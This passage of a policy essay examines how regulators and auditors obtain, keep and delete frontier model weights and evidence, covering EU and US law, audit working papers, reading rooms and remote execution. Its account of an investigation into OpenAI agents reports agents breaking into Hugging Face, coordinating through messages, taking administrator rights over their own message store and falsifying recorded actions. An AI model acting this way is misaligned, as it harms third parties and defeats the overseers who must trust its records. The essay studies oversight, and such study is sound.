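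The NSA wants access to more models than the order's definition covers. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, wanted access to every model but would not name the companies taking part. Kosiba said the NSA was discussing tests with developers, according to *Tim Kosiba* (Bennet, 2026). In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

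If that is accurate, a developer that wants to release its model may not feel free to refuse a request, even though no law requires it to agree. It also has no subpoena to contest before a judge. The missing terms matter more because the NSA is an intelligence agency and might want to reuse a test model in its own operations. But VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models properly, so excluding it would weaken the tests.

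Congress could replace this arrangement with a legal duty. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to provide material on request, possibly including the underlying code, training data and model weights, and could not deploy a system without complying.

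Such a law would at least be public, and a court could review it. Developers might still be able to object under *Patel* if they had no chance to contest a demand before complying. *Monsanto* would help them less, because a company that submits weights as a published condition of deployment, like one that submitted pesticide data after 1978, can't easily claim that the government broke a promise.

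### Which texts deal with retention?

Most of the access provisions cover how a government can obtain material but include little about what happens to it afterward. The CFTC's five-year rule would have applied to the trading firms' own records and set no limit on how long the agency could keep a copy. Any rule in the US framework on what the NSA may keep after the 30 days could be in the documents that the administration is withholding. Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* notes that the June order emphasizes protecting intellectual property, but an agency can protect a file without deleting it.

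The EU comes closest to a published answer on when a government must delete what it obtains. Its 2026 procedural rules contain no deletion deadline of their own, but they refer to Article 78 of the AI Act, which covers confidentiality and includes a duty to delete. When the Commission lets an accused company's outside lawyers and experts read confidential files, it has to specify how long they may do so, but it sets no comparable period for itself.

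The Commission will also have reasons to keep evidence for a long time. It has five years to fine a developer for a violation, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A court case can extend that limit. The evidence may include source code, because a developer contesting the Commission's findings can submit its code in its defense.

### Routine inspection, with an order for copies

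A subpoena limits how much an agency collects, because someone has to list the material and a judge may review the list. But it tends to come late, after a leak, a complaint or an accident, and customers and investors may take it as a sign of guilt even if the agency only wants to understand what happened. Routine examinations can find a problem before it harms anyone, and they don't single out a developer if every developer is examined. But examiners who can ask for anything may collect and keep documents just in case they need them later. The CFTC expected Regulation AT to cover about 120 firms. If the agency had routinely collected their code, one intruder could have stolen the trading methods of much of the industry.

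A mixed rule could allow early inspection but limit copying. Supervisors would routinely examine weights, code and data on the developer's systems, run their tests there and leave with the results. To take a copy, they would need a formal order that identified the files, explained why inspection was not enough, and stated where they would store the copy and when they would delete it. The developer could contest the order before a judge, but would have to keep the files unchanged in the meantime.

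Parts of this rule already exist. The CFTC's revised proposal had firms preserve their code and let staff read it on site, but it required the same vote whether staff read the code or took it away. The US bank regulators' 2026 approach treats copying separately, but leaves the decision to the examiners' superiors. Neither gives the company a hearing before someone outside the agency.

In the US, officials who examine a developer's files without its consent are conducting a search, even if they take nothing, so the inspection would need a legal basis. Congress would have to let developers contest the inspection in advance, or regulate the industry closely enough to satisfy *Burger*. The EU already has the power to inspect, so the Commission could adopt much of the mixed rule by banning copying in the conditions of its access decisions.

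The rule would also need to define "copy" carefully. An examiner who photographs 50 pages of source code has copied them, and one who records enough of a model's internal numbers may be able to reconstruct part of it. Short extracts that support a finding should be exempt, or supervisors would have to go to court over their own notes. Inspecting weights has to include running the model, because nobody can learn much by looking at billions of numbers.

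The rule would be hardest to apply in an emergency. If officials had good reason to think a developer was about to destroy evidence, waiting for a hearing could defeat the investigation. They could seal the files where they are, as *Patel* allows police to guard a hotel register, or deposit an encrypted copy with the court until the judge decides. Court orders for a copy should be rare, since few audits need one. If supervisors had to apply for an order at almost every audit, that would probably mean the terms of inspection were too narrow.

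## What must authorities and auditors keep, and what must they delete?

EU law requires an authority that takes a copy of a model to delete the copy once it no longer needs it. In the US, a federal agency that deletes such a copy without approval may be breaking the law.

### The AI Act's duty to delete

The clearest deletion rule is in the EU AI Act's *Article 78*, which binds both the Commission and national authorities. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once it is no longer needed for its original purpose. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says that information developers submit under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is treated the same way.

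The European Commission's 2026 procedural rules extend the duty to outside experts it appoints to evaluate models. These experts must also keep the sensitive information they receive available to the Commission, so they could break the rules by deleting a file too early as well as by keeping it too long. The safest course for an expert is probably to give the Commission whatever it needs and then delete their own copy, but the rules don't describe a handover.

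Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes "strictly necessary" as an undefined term that sets too high a threshold for regulators. But the term could at least limit copying, because if the Commission can run its tests on the developer's servers, the developer can argue that a copy of the weights isn't strictly necessary.

The duty to delete applies to "the data collected". That phrase would cover weights, source code and training data, but probably not the authority's own notes and reports. Recorded activations are harder to classify, because the developer's model produces them in response to the authority's tests.

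Article 78 requires police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves to keep the technical documentation on their premises. Only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it, but they can obtain a copy. There is no similar rule for private developers.

### When does the need end?

Article 78 does not specify who decides that the authority no longer needs the data, so the authority will probably decide for itself. It doesn't have to tell the developer when it deletes a file, or certify that it has done so.

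A Commission request for access to a model must state its purpose, which gives the developer some indication of how long the Commission may need to keep the material. That need could end with the Commission's decision if the purpose is to check whether the developer tested the model properly before release, but it could last as long as anyone uses the model if the purpose is to monitor systemic risk.

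Legal proceedings can add years to the time an authority needs to keep source code. Suppose a violation ends in January 2027 and the Commission copies the developer's source code that year. The ten-year limit on fines would let the Commission impose one as late as January 2037. If the developer then challenged the fine in court for three years, the Commission could plausibly claim to need the code until 2040. The Commission would have another five years to collect the fine, but it would hardly need the code to do that.

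The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed without a fine, for example if the developer gave it misleading information or the model's risks changed significantly, so it might want to keep the files. But if the mere possibility of reopening counted as a need, the Commission would rarely have to delete anything. The rule would have more effect if it were read to let the Commission keep files only when it has a specific reason to expect further proceedings.

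Some delay in deletion protects the developer. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer's outside lawyers and experts can usually inspect the full file. If the Commission had already deleted a test log that supported the developer's defense, the developer would be worse off.

Article 78 also requires deletion "in accordance with applicable Union or national law". This may mean only that authorities must follow the usual deletion procedures, or it may let archive laws override the duty to delete. When one authority deletes its copy, copies held by others remain. The article lets European authorities share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it, but doesn't require those regulators to delete it.

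### The Federal Records Act

US federal agencies, by contrast, may not destroy records except through the procedures in federal law, and anyone who willfully and unlawfully does so can face up to three years in prison. The Federal Records Act defines records broadly, as recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is "preserved or appropriate for preservation" as evidence of the agency's activities or for the value of the information itself.

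A federal testing center that received a developer's weights would receive them in the course of public business. The center could argue that the weights were not "appropriate for preservation", since its report would be better evidence of what it did. That argument is reasonable but untested, so an official who relied on it would be taking a risk.

An agency gets approval to delete records through a disposal schedule. It describes a category of records and proposes how long to keep them. The National Archives reviews the proposal and invites public comment, and the Archivist of the United States decides whether to approve it. Under an approved schedule, the agency destroys temporary records when their retention period ends and transfers permanent ones to the National Archives. Until an approved schedule covers a record, the agency must treat it as permanent.

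The Archives also issues general schedules for types of records that many agencies have. One covers "intermediary records", which an agency uses to create a later record and can destroy once it has verified the final version and no longer needs them for its work. Weights that an agency ran only to produce a test report might qualify, but a schedule written for model weights would be safer. It could, for example, require deletion 30 days after the final report.

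The Records Act therefore conflicts less with the EU's rule than it appears to. The Act doesn't require an agency to keep weights for decades, but the agency needs an approved schedule before it can delete them. An agency that accepts a model before seeking a schedule may have to keep the model for months while it waits for approval.

Returning the files wouldn't avoid the problem, because the law also prohibits agencies from "alienating" records, which includes giving them away. A developer that tests its model with the government under a "return or destroy" agreement should therefore ask which disposal schedule makes the promise lawful.

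### Freedom of information and trade secrets

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone, including a competitor, request an agency's records. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person or company.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper sought individual stores' food stamp revenue. The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Unreleased weights and private source code should easily meet this test if the developer gets that assurance in writing. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization.

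An agency's own test results, such as a finding that a model can help break into a power station, have less protection because the agency didn't obtain them from the developer. Exemption 4 would probably still cover any passages that reveal the developer's secrets, but the agency would need another exemption, such as the one for classified information, to withhold the rest. FOIA requests are therefore more likely to expose derived material than weights.

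An agency also can't delete a record to avoid answering a request it has already received. It may therefore have to keep a file past its scheduled disposal date, even if it eventually withholds every page.

### Does viewing without copying keep weights outside these laws?

In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court considered data that a federal agency had paid for but never collected. University researchers had used federal grants to study diabetes treatments in more than 1,000 people. Their findings suggested that some common drugs might be dangerous, and the Food and Drug Administration proposed new warning labels. Doctors who disputed the findings requested the raw data under FOIA.

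The government had a right to inspect the data and to take permanent custody of them, but had never done either. The Court held that the data were not agency records, because FOIA applies to records that an agency has obtained, not to ones it could have obtained. The Court drew partly on the wording of the Federal Records Act, so the same reasoning probably applies to the duty to preserve records.

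Developers benefit when officials examine a model without taking a copy. If officials test the model on the developer's servers and leave the weights there, the weights are probably not agency records. In that case, nobody can request them under FOIA, and the agency needs no schedule to dispose of them. A legal power to demand the weights wouldn't change this unless the agency used it.

*Forsham* has limits. Anything the officials take away, such as screenshots, transcripts or an extract of code, can become a record. An agency can also control data it does not physically hold. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), a federal appeals court found that survey data held by a private contractor were agency records because the agency had closely supervised their collection and relied on the results. A developer's weights are different because the developer made them for its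 own business. But if an agency paid a research center to store a copy for it, *Burka* would be the closer precedent.

The Records Act also requires agencies to document their decisions adequately. If an agency persuaded a developer to delay a release because of something its staff saw on a screen, it would legally have to keep some record of it. The staff might have to copy the relevant test results or a few lines of code, but they normally wouldn't need to copy the whole model.

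### Demands on a retained copy

Courts can override a planned deletion. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. News publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement had asked for the logs as evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, but under the order it had to keep many of them. The duty to save new logs ended that September. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

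The order concerned a developer's own logs, but auditors can face similar demands because litigants in US federal courts can subpoena documents from outsiders to a lawsuit. If someone sued a developer over a cyberattack, both sides might want an evaluator's transcripts. An evaluator that had deleted them on schedule, before it had any reason to expect a demand, would have nothing to produce. One that still held them might have to keep them until the case ended, and could end up in a dispute about who else may see them. If it also held the weights, the litigants could ask for those too.

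New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, creates an office that will receive incident reports and summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the revised law, allows the office to share both with other government bodies at its discretion. The office must restrict the summaries to authorized staff, but it has no specific duty to delete them.

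The reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, even after the office forwards them. But a New York statute can't change what another state's law requires of that state's agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could save developers from filing duplicate reports, but it would also spread copies among agencies with different disclosure and disposal rules, unless the states agreed on common rules first.

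### What financial auditors keep

Financial auditing has long separated the evidence for a finding from the thing audited. After the energy company Enron's fraud came to light in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was found to have shredded many related documents. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that required auditors of public companies to keep their working papers for at least seven years. The details are in AS 1215, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors.

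Working papers must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the original auditors did, what they found and how they reached their conclusions. If an auditor checks 60 invoices to see whether a company's reported sales were real, the file identifies the invoices, describes how the auditor checked them and records any discrepancies. It also includes copies or extracts of important contracts, but the auditor doesn't take the company's accounting system.

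AS 1215 also controls changes to the file. The auditor has a short period after issuing the report to assemble the final version, and then can't remove anything until the seven years are over. Additions must show who made them, when and why. An AI auditor could use the same rule to prevent anyone from quietly discarding a test that contradicted the conclusion.

Public companies must keep their own books, so an investigator who doubts a financial auditor's file can usually check the original invoices. But an AI developer could retire the tested model and delete its weights, and then nobody could rerun the test, even with the auditor's transcripts. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication depends on lasting access to the same model, even after newer versions replace it. The working-paper approach is therefore much stronger for AI if the developer must also preserve what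 the auditor tested.

### Record-keeping rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI rules require developers to keep several kinds of documents, but not the weights that an evaluator tested. The table compares these rules with the financial standard.

| Rule | Who keeps the record | What they keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | Detailed descriptions of its model evaluations and their results | At least 10 years after release |
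| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developer | Tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Developer | Information it redacted from its published documents | 5 years |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Information it redacted from its published documents | 5 years |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Developer | Unredacted audit reports | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years |
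| AS 1215 (financial audits) | Auditor | Working papers | 7 years |

Under the EU Code of Practice, developers should not store or analyze outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. As a result, the evaluator may hold the only complete transcripts of its work. If its contract requires it to delete them at the end of the audit, the best evidence for its findings could be lost.

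**New York.** The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 came closest to requiring a checkable record. It would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests and results "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That requirement disappeared after the governor negotiated changes that, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), replaced much of the text with provisions similar to California's.

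Under the amended law, large developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty applies only to what a developer redacts, so the provision doesn't require it to keep the underlying tests if its summary never included their details.

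California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same five-year duty and the same gap. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it emphasizes truthful public summaries and internal retention, and doesn't require audits.

On July 7, 2026, **Illinois** Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. Wilson Sonsini explains that auditors must receive all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents.

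Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In US accounting, that phrase usually refers to the standards for auditing private companies, which require auditors to keep their documentation for at least five years. If Illinois means the same thing, AI auditors will have to keep their documentation too. But they must also obey the developer's security and confidentiality rules, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. These duties would conflict if a developer's rules required auditors to destroy their documentation within 30 days. The state could resolve this before 2028 by specifying which duty takes priority.

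DLA Piper also notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports. The developer must keep them, but officials who want to read one later may have to use a separate legal power to get it. If the auditor has destroyed its copy by then, only the audited company will have the full version.

### Destruction clauses in private contracts

Developers seldom publish their contracts with evaluators, so outsiders can't say how a typical contract treats transcripts or weights. Ordinary commercial confidentiality agreements give some idea. They commonly require the recipient to return or destroy confidential information when the work ends or when the owner asks, and sometimes to certify in writing that it has done so. Many let the recipient keep copies that the law requires and copies in routine backups.

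These terms suit a business plan better than a model, because a forgotten backup of a model's weights is a complete copy of the product. If an evaluator must hold weights, the contract could require it to encrypt them from the start with a key used for nothing else. At the end, the evaluator would destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. This works only if the evaluator never saved an unencrypted copy and no one else has the key.

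A standard clause can also require the evaluator to destroy too much. If "confidential information" includes everything the evaluator learned from the model, it covers the transcripts and scores behind the published findings. A developer that disliked a finding could ask the evaluator to destroy them and then challenge it to prove its claim. Hurel and colleagues recommend duties to destroy data as well as policies for keeping transcripts securely, with developers and evaluators jointly responsible. A contract that followed this advice would need different terms for the model and the evidence.

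A contract can't guarantee that an evaluator will delete material despite a valid court order. But it can require the evaluator to tell the developer promptly about any legal demand for the material, where the law allows, and to hand over no more than the demand requires. The developer could then ask the court to narrow the demand or restrict who may see the files. If the evaluator is a small nonprofit that can't afford a long legal dispute, the contract should also specify who pays the lawyers.

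## Can auditors work on the developer's premises or by remote execution?

An auditor that doesn't take copies of the developer's files doesn't need a clause requiring it to destroy them. It can examine the material on the developer's premises, as banks asked their examiners to do after the OCC breach. It can also use remote execution, where it sends a test to the developer, whose computers run it alongside the weights and return only approved results. With either method, the auditor ends up with only notes or scores, but the developer keeps control of the machines, the records and often the wording of the published findings.

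### Reading rooms

The US government uses controlled rooms for some of its statistics, as OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains. At a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a researcher with special sworn status enters without any electronic devices and works at a secure computer. The researcher then gives the analysis code to one of the center's analysts and leaves without the results. If the project passes review, the center's staff run the code and send the researcher the output.

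A developer could let auditors read source code under similar rules, on a computer with no network connection and with a cap on printing. A codebase of a million lines would fill 20,000 pages at 50 lines per page, so a cap of 200 pages would let an auditor print at most 1% of it. But a valuable technique may fit on one page, so the developer would want to approve each page. The auditor would want a record of every refusal, so that readers of its report could judge whether the missing pages mattered.

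Notes are harder to control than printouts. An auditor who can't take notes away will struggle to write an accurate report, but notes can reproduce code line by line. If the developer checks the notes during the audit, it learns which parts of the code the auditor finds suspicious. A third party could check them for copied code instead. After the audit, the auditor could keep only the passages that support its findings and destroy the rest.

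Examining weights requires a different kind of room, because the auditor has to run the model and record its internal computations. This takes expensive computing equipment, which the developer will normally have to supply.

Auditors on the premises can also learn things that aren't in any file. Anthropic expects the evaluators it embeds to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. An auditor with only a copy of the weights could measure what the model does but couldn't find out why staff had skipped a safety test.

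### The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behavior at its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked with them under contract. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyze the evidence.

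OpenAI and METR originally planned two days of work. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps.

| Visit in 2026 | Agent transcripts available | Limit on AI analysis, in tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 285, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the intrusion | 40 million at first |
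| August 5–6 | The same set | 180 million |
| August 15–16 | A broader, overlapping set of 1,196 | 400 million |

The investigators also received the messages that agents had left for one another, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the team read dated from July 7 or later. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test they were taking contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how far the security breach had spread, and whether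 OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

The team couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. This was a reasonable security measure, but it meant the team could only read what the model had done. They couldn't repeat a situation with one detail changed, for example to see whether agents with solvable tasks would still have joined the attack.

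### Who edited the findings?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. One noted removal was some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100, so they had to paraphrase some for the public.

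METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh account could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They acknowledged that this affected their judgment as they drafted and edited their account and negotiated redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

Critics argued that the investigation wasn't independent, because OpenAI could edit the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They also considered the team too small and the questions too narrow. Some objected that the investigators had relied for much of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR shared this worry. It found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

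The outside report was unflattering to OpenAI even though OpenAI had the right to redact it. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's own report disappointing and found the outside one far more alarming. The limits on scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did, because readers can see that OpenAI removed a passage about training but can't know what the investigators would have found if they had been free to examine training.

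METR had asked for more. On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to do the following:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations
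- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the agents had worked
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents had occurred in training.

METR also suggested that the most thorough investigations include retraining a model without parts of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared. A full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI could have allowed all of this on its premises if it had kept the main model available there under guard.

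OpenAI didn't have to allow any of it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents", and Goyal and colleagues conclude that the attack did not trigger that duty. Investigators who need a developer's permission have little power to refuse its terms.

### Deeper access, with more redactions

Anthropic gave METR much broader access in October 2026, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence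 it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic gives this kind of arrangement as its reason for inviting evaluators in. Some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company shows it to outsiders, who publish their reasoned conclusions and what evidence they can. Whether that is enough depends on how well people understand the subject. If an auditor reports that a lending model approves two groups at the same rate, most readers know what the auditor measured and how it could be wrong. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment.

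On-site work can protect a developer's secrets but leave almost nothing for another expert to check. A list of redactions helps because a regulator or later auditor then knows what to ask for.

### Remote execution, step by step

Visits are expensive, and few evaluators can place staff in every developer's offices. With remote execution, the auditor stays at home. OpenMined describes how this works with its software, PySyft:

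1. The developer sets up a server and loads it with the real material and a mock version, which has fake contents.
2. The auditor downloads the mock version and uses it to write a test.
3. The auditor submits the test to the developer.
4. The developer reads the code and decides whether to allow it, either by hand or with an automatic rule.
5. The server runs the approved code on the real material, and the auditor downloads the answer.

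An ordinary interface to a model offers a fixed set of functions, so an auditor whose question those functions don't cover has to wait for the developer's engineers to build a new one. Under OpenMined's approach, the auditor writes the new function and the developer only has to approve it. OpenMined's first tutorial applies the method to a log of users' activity and leaves training data and the model itself to later tutorials. Testing the weights of a large model would follow the same steps but need far more computing power.

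An auditor may want to know whether a closed model's activations reveal when it is lying. Goyal and colleagues could run their lie-detection experiment on their own machines because they used open models. For a closed model, the auditor would submit the same experiment as a program to run on the developer's server. The server would ask the model 3,000 questions, record one hidden layer for each reply, and compress each recording to 256 numbers. It would then train a small detector on most of the replies and use the rest to calculate AUROC, which measures how well the detector separates lies from honest replies.

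The developer could release the material from any of these stages. Assuming that each reply has 200 tokens, the layer has 8,000 numbers per token and each number takes two bytes, the auditor could receive any of the following:

| What leaves the server | Approximate size | What the auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded activations | 9.6 gigabytes | Try new methods and look for unexpected patterns |
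| The 256-number summaries | 1.5 megabytes | Train other detectors and recheck the score |
| The trained detector, with 30,000 parameters | 60 kilobytes | Ask the developer to run it on other replies |
| The AUROC | A few bytes | Report how well this detector did on this test |

If the auditor takes away only the score, it has nothing to store that would help a thief, but it also can't tell whether the detector recognized lies or some accident of the test, such as lies being longer than honest replies. The summaries would be a better compromise when the developer can accept them, because they let the auditor check for such accidents without holding the full activations.

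### What an output check can stop

The developer can calculate a ceiling on how much information leaves. If it releases *k* results, each of which can take one of *m* values, the auditor receives at most

*k* × log₂(*m*) bits.

An AUROC rounded to two decimal places can take 101 values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so each score carries less than 7 bits. A thousand scores carry less than a kilobyte. A thief would need about 170 billion scores to extract a 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion parameters.

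Such a ceiling protects the weights but not small secrets. A dishonest auditor could submit a program that ignores the lie test, counts the model's layers and returns the count as a score. A score of 0.80 would seem to come from a moderately good lie detector but would mean that the model has 80 layers. The reviewer has to read the code as well as the output, but a skilled programmer could make the trick hard to spot.

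Results can also reveal more together than separately. Suppose an auditor asks for the average income in 100 training records, then for the average in 99 of them. If the answers are $50,000 and $49,500, the missing person's income is 100 × $50,000 − 99 × $49,500, or $99,500. A rule that every average must include at least 50 people would allow both requests. The developer would have to compare each request with earlier ones, or add enough random error to every answer to hide any one person's income. That much error could also hide a real difference between small groups.

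### What the checks cost

Waiting for the developer to approve each test slows an audit. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days for an evaluation. If each approval takes two business days, the auditor can run at most ten tests that build on one another in 20 days, even if the tests themselves take no time. An auditor on the premises might try ten ideas in a morning. Automatic approval would help with standard requests, such as an accuracy score in an agreed form, but not with questions that nobody anticipated, which are the most interesting part of an investigation.

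Remote auditors may also misread what they receive because they can't explore the data themselves. The investigators at OpenAI first thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. A remote auditor who asked how many messages mentioned the term could have received the correct number and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Mock data wouldn't have helped, because the people who create it can include only what they already know is in the real data.

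The developer also has to decide what counts as an acceptable result. In OpenMined's process, the owner of the material must approve both running the code and releasing the answer. A developer could use that power to block an embarrassing finding and call it a security decision. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on the form of the result before the test, such as a single AUROC to two decimal places. The developer would then have to release any result in that form, good or bad. The auditor could also publish how many requests the developer refused.

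These drawbacks matter least for repeated measurements and most for investigations. A regulator that wants the same fairness score from 50 companies could write one program and have each company run it. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, the regulator would learn more by sending people on site.

### Relying on the developer's machines

An auditor who works on the developer's computers has to trust much of what appears on the screen. The developer may learn what the test contains, supply the wrong model, or omit or lose evidence.

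Remote execution can let the developer see the test questions in advance. METR makes a secret copy of its testing code for each project, but OpenMined's process requires the developer to read the code before running it. The developer could then prepare the model for those questions. To prevent this, the auditor could submit the program for review and hold back the questions until the run begins. The developer's server would still receive them, so the auditor should not reuse them on the developer's next model. On-site auditors have the same problem if the developer records what they type. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off such logging where necessary, but an evaluator working by invitation can only ask the developer to do so.

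**The developer might supply the wrong model.** It might let auditors test a cautious version and then release another, or staff might load an old file by mistake. If the model is already public, the auditor can send the same prompts to the public service and to the model supplied for the audit, then compare the word probabilities. Large differences would suggest that they are different models. A close match is reassuring only for the prompts the auditor tried, since the developer could have changed how the model behaves on other subjects. If the model isn't public yet, the auditor would have to make the comparison after release. The auditor shouldn't rely on analyzing activations to find a swap, because in Goyal and colleagues' experiments even methods with the deepest access detected manipulated answers only moderately well.

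An auditor may likewise find no fault in a safety filter's source code while customers use a program that the developer built from different code. To check, the auditor could build the program from the code in the room and compare it with the one that is running. But two builds of the same code can differ, for instance because the build tool records the date or a folder's location. The developer would have to make its builds repeatable before the comparison could prove much.

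**Choosing the evidence.** OpenAI selected the transcripts that METR's team read, so the team tested whether the selection was complete. It randomly sampled 100 messages between agents and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this, METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is enough to expose a large gap. If agents missing from the transcripts had written 5% of the messages, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

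The test worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. But OpenAI supplied both, so the test couldn't have exposed a company that removed an agent's messages along with its transcript. METR noticed no sign that OpenAI had done this. An auditor with more power could choose the records directly from the developer's systems, or compare the developer's records with someone else's, such as the logs that Hugging Face, the victim, had in this case.

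Records can disappear even when no one intends to mislead. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored their messages, and they could probably have changed or deleted some before OpenAI copied them on July 20. METR thought it unlikely that they had, but couldn't rule it out. Agents had also falsified some of the actions recorded in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments.

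A developer can reduce such losses by freezing a copy of the logs as soon as it discovers an incident, before anyone has agreed on who will investigate. The copy should be stored where neither the agents involved nor the staff responsible for them can alter it. If the auditor's searches and notes exist only on the developer's machine, an administrator could also wipe weeks of work by mistake, and the auditor may not have time to redo it. An encrypted backup under the auditor's control would prevent that. If the backup has to stay in the building, the developer could keep it on a separate machine that its administrators can't erase.

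The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and couldn't have read them in six days without AI. OpenAI gave them the transcripts with a time limit and free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, so they depended on the company for their analysis as well as their evidence. Developers could let auditors bring an open model from another company and run it on an isolated computer in the room. That model might be less capable, but it could check a sample of the first model's conclusions, and neither company would need to send its secrets to the other.

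The auditor and developer could also move the work to a neutral host, which would run the tests and keep the records. The developer could then not swap the model unnoticed during the audit or delete a log. But the host would hold another copy of the weights that could be stolen, unless hardware isolation could keep the host from reading them. It would be cheaper to leave the weights with the developer and give the host only the audit's logs, the list of refused requests and an encrypted backup of the auditor's work.

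## What can secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs replace?

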